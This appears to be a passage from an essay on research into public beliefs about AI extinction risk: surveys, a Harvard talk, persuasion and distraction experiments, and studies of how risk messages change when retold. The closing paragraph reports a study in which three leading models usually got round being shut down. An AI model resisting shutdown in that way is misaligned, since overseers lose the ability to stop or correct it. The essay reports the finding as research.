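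When Pew asked an open question about the first technology that AI brings to mind, 29% of people said chatbots and 8% said robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Testing Moscovici's theory requires this kind of evidence, collected before anyone mentions danger. The answers suggest that relatively few Americans now think of a film robot first, though one may still come to mind when the conversation turns to extinction. Pew would have to ask the same people about extinction to find out whether the 8% draw different conclusions from the 29%.

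Surveys can also measure how far an idea has spread through unprompted answers. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asks about 300 Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts how many include AI. The question doesn't mention AI, so people can't simply agree that they have heard of the danger. The share who included AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. With samples of this size, the latest rise is probably too large to be chance, if people who sign up for online surveys are like everyone else.

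But people can name AI without knowing why it might be dangerous. "Robots" and "computers" count as correct answers, so someone who knows the idea only from *The Terminator* can pass, while someone who knows the whole theory but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are more likely will fail. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the post that reports the results, includes the caveat "I don't think the 34% by itself is a very meaningful number".

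## Experiments on persuasion, confidence and retelling

A talk about dangerous AI may leave a listener more worried, more confident in her opinion, or better able to explain why a chess program would resist being switched off. Any one of these changes can happen without the others. If she trusts the speaker, she may double her estimate of the danger and still be unable to explain why the program would resist. Researchers can measure the changes separately by questioning people before and after they encounter an argument, as long as some of the questions test understanding.

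### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin had collected objections beforehand. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and may therefore be better at interpreting what people want.

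Kestin and Soares gave the audience of about 180 the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and matched both sets of answers for 89 people. For the main question, respondents chose one of seven bands for the likelihood that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

The change was smaller than that suggests. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time and six chose a lower one. If we count each answer as the midpoint of its band, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In their abstract, Kestin and Soares give the median after the event as 70%, but that is only the midpoint of a band, as people could not give an exact figure.

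People who had heard little about the subject moved most.

| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts in the last row were self-described, and the 20% represents two of the ten. Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a downward trend weak, but suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate Kestin's objections. The other eight may instead have already known the arguments. The survey asked about earlier knowledge only after the event, so people who had just heard many new arguments may have concluded that they had known very little before. This alone would make newcomers look easier to persuade.

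Confidence rose too, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little. Those who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. But people feel surer both after learning something and after listening to a fluent speaker, and the survey had no question that could distinguish between the two. Respondents didn't have to explain the argument, apply it to a new case or say what would make it false.

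There was also no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments rather than from answering the same question again among people who had just heard that AI may kill them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have raised the answers, and that people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title. The audience's median estimate was already about ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper's list of limitations doesn't mention the missing control group. It also doesn't mention that the speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, although the paper openly identifies them. Kestin and Soares could easily have created a control group by randomly assigning half the audience to answer the whole survey before the talk and the other half to answer it only afterwards.

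### Researchers who read a short passage

Partway through his survey, Field randomly assigned each AI researcher to read one of four passages, which took less than five minutes. One was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell sums up the fears about alignment. Another came from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about technologies other than AI, and a third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Everyone rated the same nine statements before and after reading, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

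Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to conclude that the passages had any effect, and people reacted to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the *WIRED* article. Field suggests that researchers hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. The small sample could also explain the result. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, and with about 22 people per passage, the experiment would probably have detected only a large effect. The 24 who gave up may also have been those who liked their passage least.

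One reader complained that the passage extrapolated from a graph, and that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the Planck length, a scale far smaller than any atom. He understood the argument well enough to attack one of its steps. Agreement ratings taken before and after reading would not distinguish him from someone who had skimmed the passage and kept the same opinion.

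Other people's sense of risk can be easier to change. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* reports an experiment on health advice from generative AI. People rated the technology as riskier after coverage stressing its risks than after coverage stressing its benefits. The effect was large and appeared whichever kind of model they read about. Coverage that stresses risks may alarm people without teaching them how harm could happen.

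### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found a simple way to show people that they understand less than they think. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. People learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
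3. They write a step-by-step explanation of four of them, in which each step causes the next.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding of the four things again.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell once they had tried to explain how something worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found it in children and experts.

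One likely cause is that "how does it work?" can mean either how to operate a device or how its parts produce what it does. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse these two kinds of knowledge. Someone who uses a chatbot every day knows how to get a summary from it and may therefore feel that she knows how it works. Short phrases probably cause the same confusion. A person who knows when to say "stochastic parrot" can easily feel that she knows why it is supposed to be true.

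Being able to look things up may add to the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people partly count information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge. A lawmaker's assistant who can get a paragraph on instrumental convergence in ten seconds may not notice that he couldn't write it himself.

At least one experiment has tested for the illusion in people's understanding of AI systems. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that Chromik and colleagues gave people understandable explanations of an AI model's behaviour, and that these people then felt they understood the model but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. The two-server question is meant to detect the same gap between following an explanation and being able to apply it. But the people in this experiment were learning about one particular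 model, not about an argument for or against fearing AI.

Studies of teaching videos are closer to the Harvard event. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) notes that even a scientifically accurate video may lead learners to overestimate how much they understand, and that explaining the material themselves can help them find the gaps. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* attributes this overestimation to people wrongly assuming that they understand the underlying mechanism because they understand what they can observe. A clear 13-minute talk could have the same effect. The newcomers' extra 0.80 points of confidence may reflect real learning, or the talk may have given them a conclusion without the doubts that specialists attach to it. MacKenzie thought people end up in the certainty trough in this second way.

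Researchers could use Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to test how well people understand the phrases they repeat. They would ask people to rate how well they understand why an advanced AI might resist being switched off, write out the steps, answer the two-server question and then rate their understanding again. They could do the same with "it only predicts the next word", using the question of why chatbots invent journal references. People who repeat the phrases with little understanding would probably lower their ratings, while people who know the arguments would mostly keep theirs.

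The experiment would also need a group that explains something unrelated, such as how a zip works, and then rates its understanding of AI again. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If this group's ratings fall just as far, the exercise has made people more modest in general, and we can learn little from the fall about what they know of AI.

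### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the extinction warnings say they draw attention away from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords has also said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* attributed the attention superintelligence gets to the wonderful stories in books about it, which make it "a very easy thing to talk about" whether or not it is the greatest risk.

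"It's a distraction" is a compact phrase like any other, so it is worth writing out the argument behind it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it roughly like this:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, helps AI companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.
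2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues reject most of this. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this growth better than fear does. Executives in other industries dominated policy debates long before AI executives did, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, which a company would not do if it could divert everyone's attention to the future. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

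They also doubt the second premise, because attention isn't a fixed quantity and fear of a large danger may make people more willing to regulate AI in general. They concede that some priorities do compete. Removing bias and abuse from training data helps with present harms, for example, but someone worried about extinction may think it useless.

These replies rebut the strong claim that discussion of extinction has crowded out everything else. They are weaker against the claim that present harms would have received more attention without it, since a few examples of politicians dealing with deepfakes don't show how much more they might have done. Newsom's veto even supports the critics a little, because the legislature had to spend time passing the bill before he could veto it. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction, but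 this doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly Americans and the rest British. Each group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between groups. Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

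The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the latter increase is doubtful. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

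The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three or four false positives if none of the effects were real. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the threshold (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

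So reading about extinction probably doesn't make people care much less about present harms, at least in the first few minutes afterward. The experiments don't settle the other complaints in the first premise, about money, executives and legislation. Legislators could still spend their session on superintelligence even if people stayed just as angry about biased mortgage software.

Campaigners may also find that extinction messages don't work very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such messages have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. The researchers work for communications and policy organisations, so they have a professional interest in which message succeeds. But their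 advice fits the higher ratings that Hoes and Gilardi found for immediate risks.

The result was then simplified as it was repeated. In the body of the paper, Hoes and Gilardi write that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, while the title is a flat denial. In the university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. On social media she announced that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". A blogger who takes extinction seriously objected to her choice of words, but like her he simplified the experiments in the direction he preferred, telling his readers in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

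The paper also slips when it says that the 5% median from a survey of researchers "is now referred to as 'p(doom)'", because the term covers anyone's estimate. Two political scientists who study stories about AI wrote the paper, and they are in Fleck's outer circle on AI forecasting.

### Passing a warning along

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment in which people passed information about a risk along a chain, as in the game of telephone. The content gradually disappeared as the message was passed on, but the sense of danger spread and grew.

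Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, ran a similar experiment with 154 people in 14 chains. Half the chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and half with food additives, which they mostly don't. The first person in each chain read four articles, totalling about 1,500 words, that gave a balanced account of dangers and advantages. That person wrote a message for the next, who read only the message and wrote another. After the fifth person, the chain split into two branches, each of which continued to an eighth person. In one branch, the sixth person read both the latest message and the original articles. In the other, the sixth person read only the message.

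| At each retelling | Nuclear energy | Food additives |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a statement vanished | 37% | 35% |
| Chance that a statement was distorted | 43% | 46% |
| Chance that a new statement appeared | 45% | 37% |
| Negative share of statements, over the whole chain | 74% | 65% |

Messages became more negative as people passed them along, and participants rated the subject about 13 points riskier on a 100-point scale at the end of the experiment than at the start. The rise in negative statements was clear for nuclear energy but not for food additives. However, Jagiello and Hills found no significant difference between the two trends, so the experiment doesn't prove that dread makes messages turn negative faster. They did find that the nuclear messages were more negative overall.

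Reading the source improved accuracy. At the sixth position in the chain, people who read the original articles as well as the message distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for people who read only the message. But the article readers' messages about nuclear energy were still more negative than those at the start of the chain, and not significantly less negative than those from people who hadn't seen the articles. With only seven chains per subject, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement in tone. Still, a reporter who checks the original paper after weeks of alarming headlines may get the details right but keep the alarming tone.

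People who knew more about the subject beforehand passed on a smaller share of negative statements, an effect that was clear for food additives but uncertain for nuclear energy. They also changed their own opinions less, like the better-informed people at Harvard, who changed theirs least.

Small losses add up quickly when a result is retold several times. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a research paper states ten qualifications and each person who retells its result keeps 80% of the ones they received. On average, eight remain after one retelling and about three after five (10 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 3.3), although nobody in the chain was especially careless. In the experiments, nearly two-thirds of statements survived each retelling, and at that rate only about a tenth would remain after five. But Jagiello and Hills counted all kinds of statement and didn't check whether qualifications disappear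 faster than the rest.

Real chains differ from this. Many reporters read the original document, so their chain is only one step long, and someone with a different opinion may restore a condition that earlier retellings dropped. Phrases also stop shrinking once they are as short as "paperclip maximizer". The largest losses probably come in the first few retellings, when an argument of several pages is reduced to a sentence.

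Retelling need not make a message more frightening either. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* summarises earlier findings that people tend to pass on whatever fits their existing view of a risk and neglect the rest, which can widen disagreement between groups. A chain of people who think the fear of AI is silly should therefore make a report less alarming with each retelling.

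Neither chain experiment was about AI, but the shutdown study by Schlatter and colleagues would make good starting material for one that is. They found that three leading models usually got round the shutdown, which alarms people, and that clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance, which reassures them. Researchers could start some chains among people who fear advanced AI and others among people who don't, and record how many retellings each result survives. If the worried groups drop the result about instructions and the other groups drop the one about resistance, people are choosing what to keep. If both drop the instructions first, the more likely explanation is that "AI resisted being shut down" is easier to remember than the conditions under which it did.
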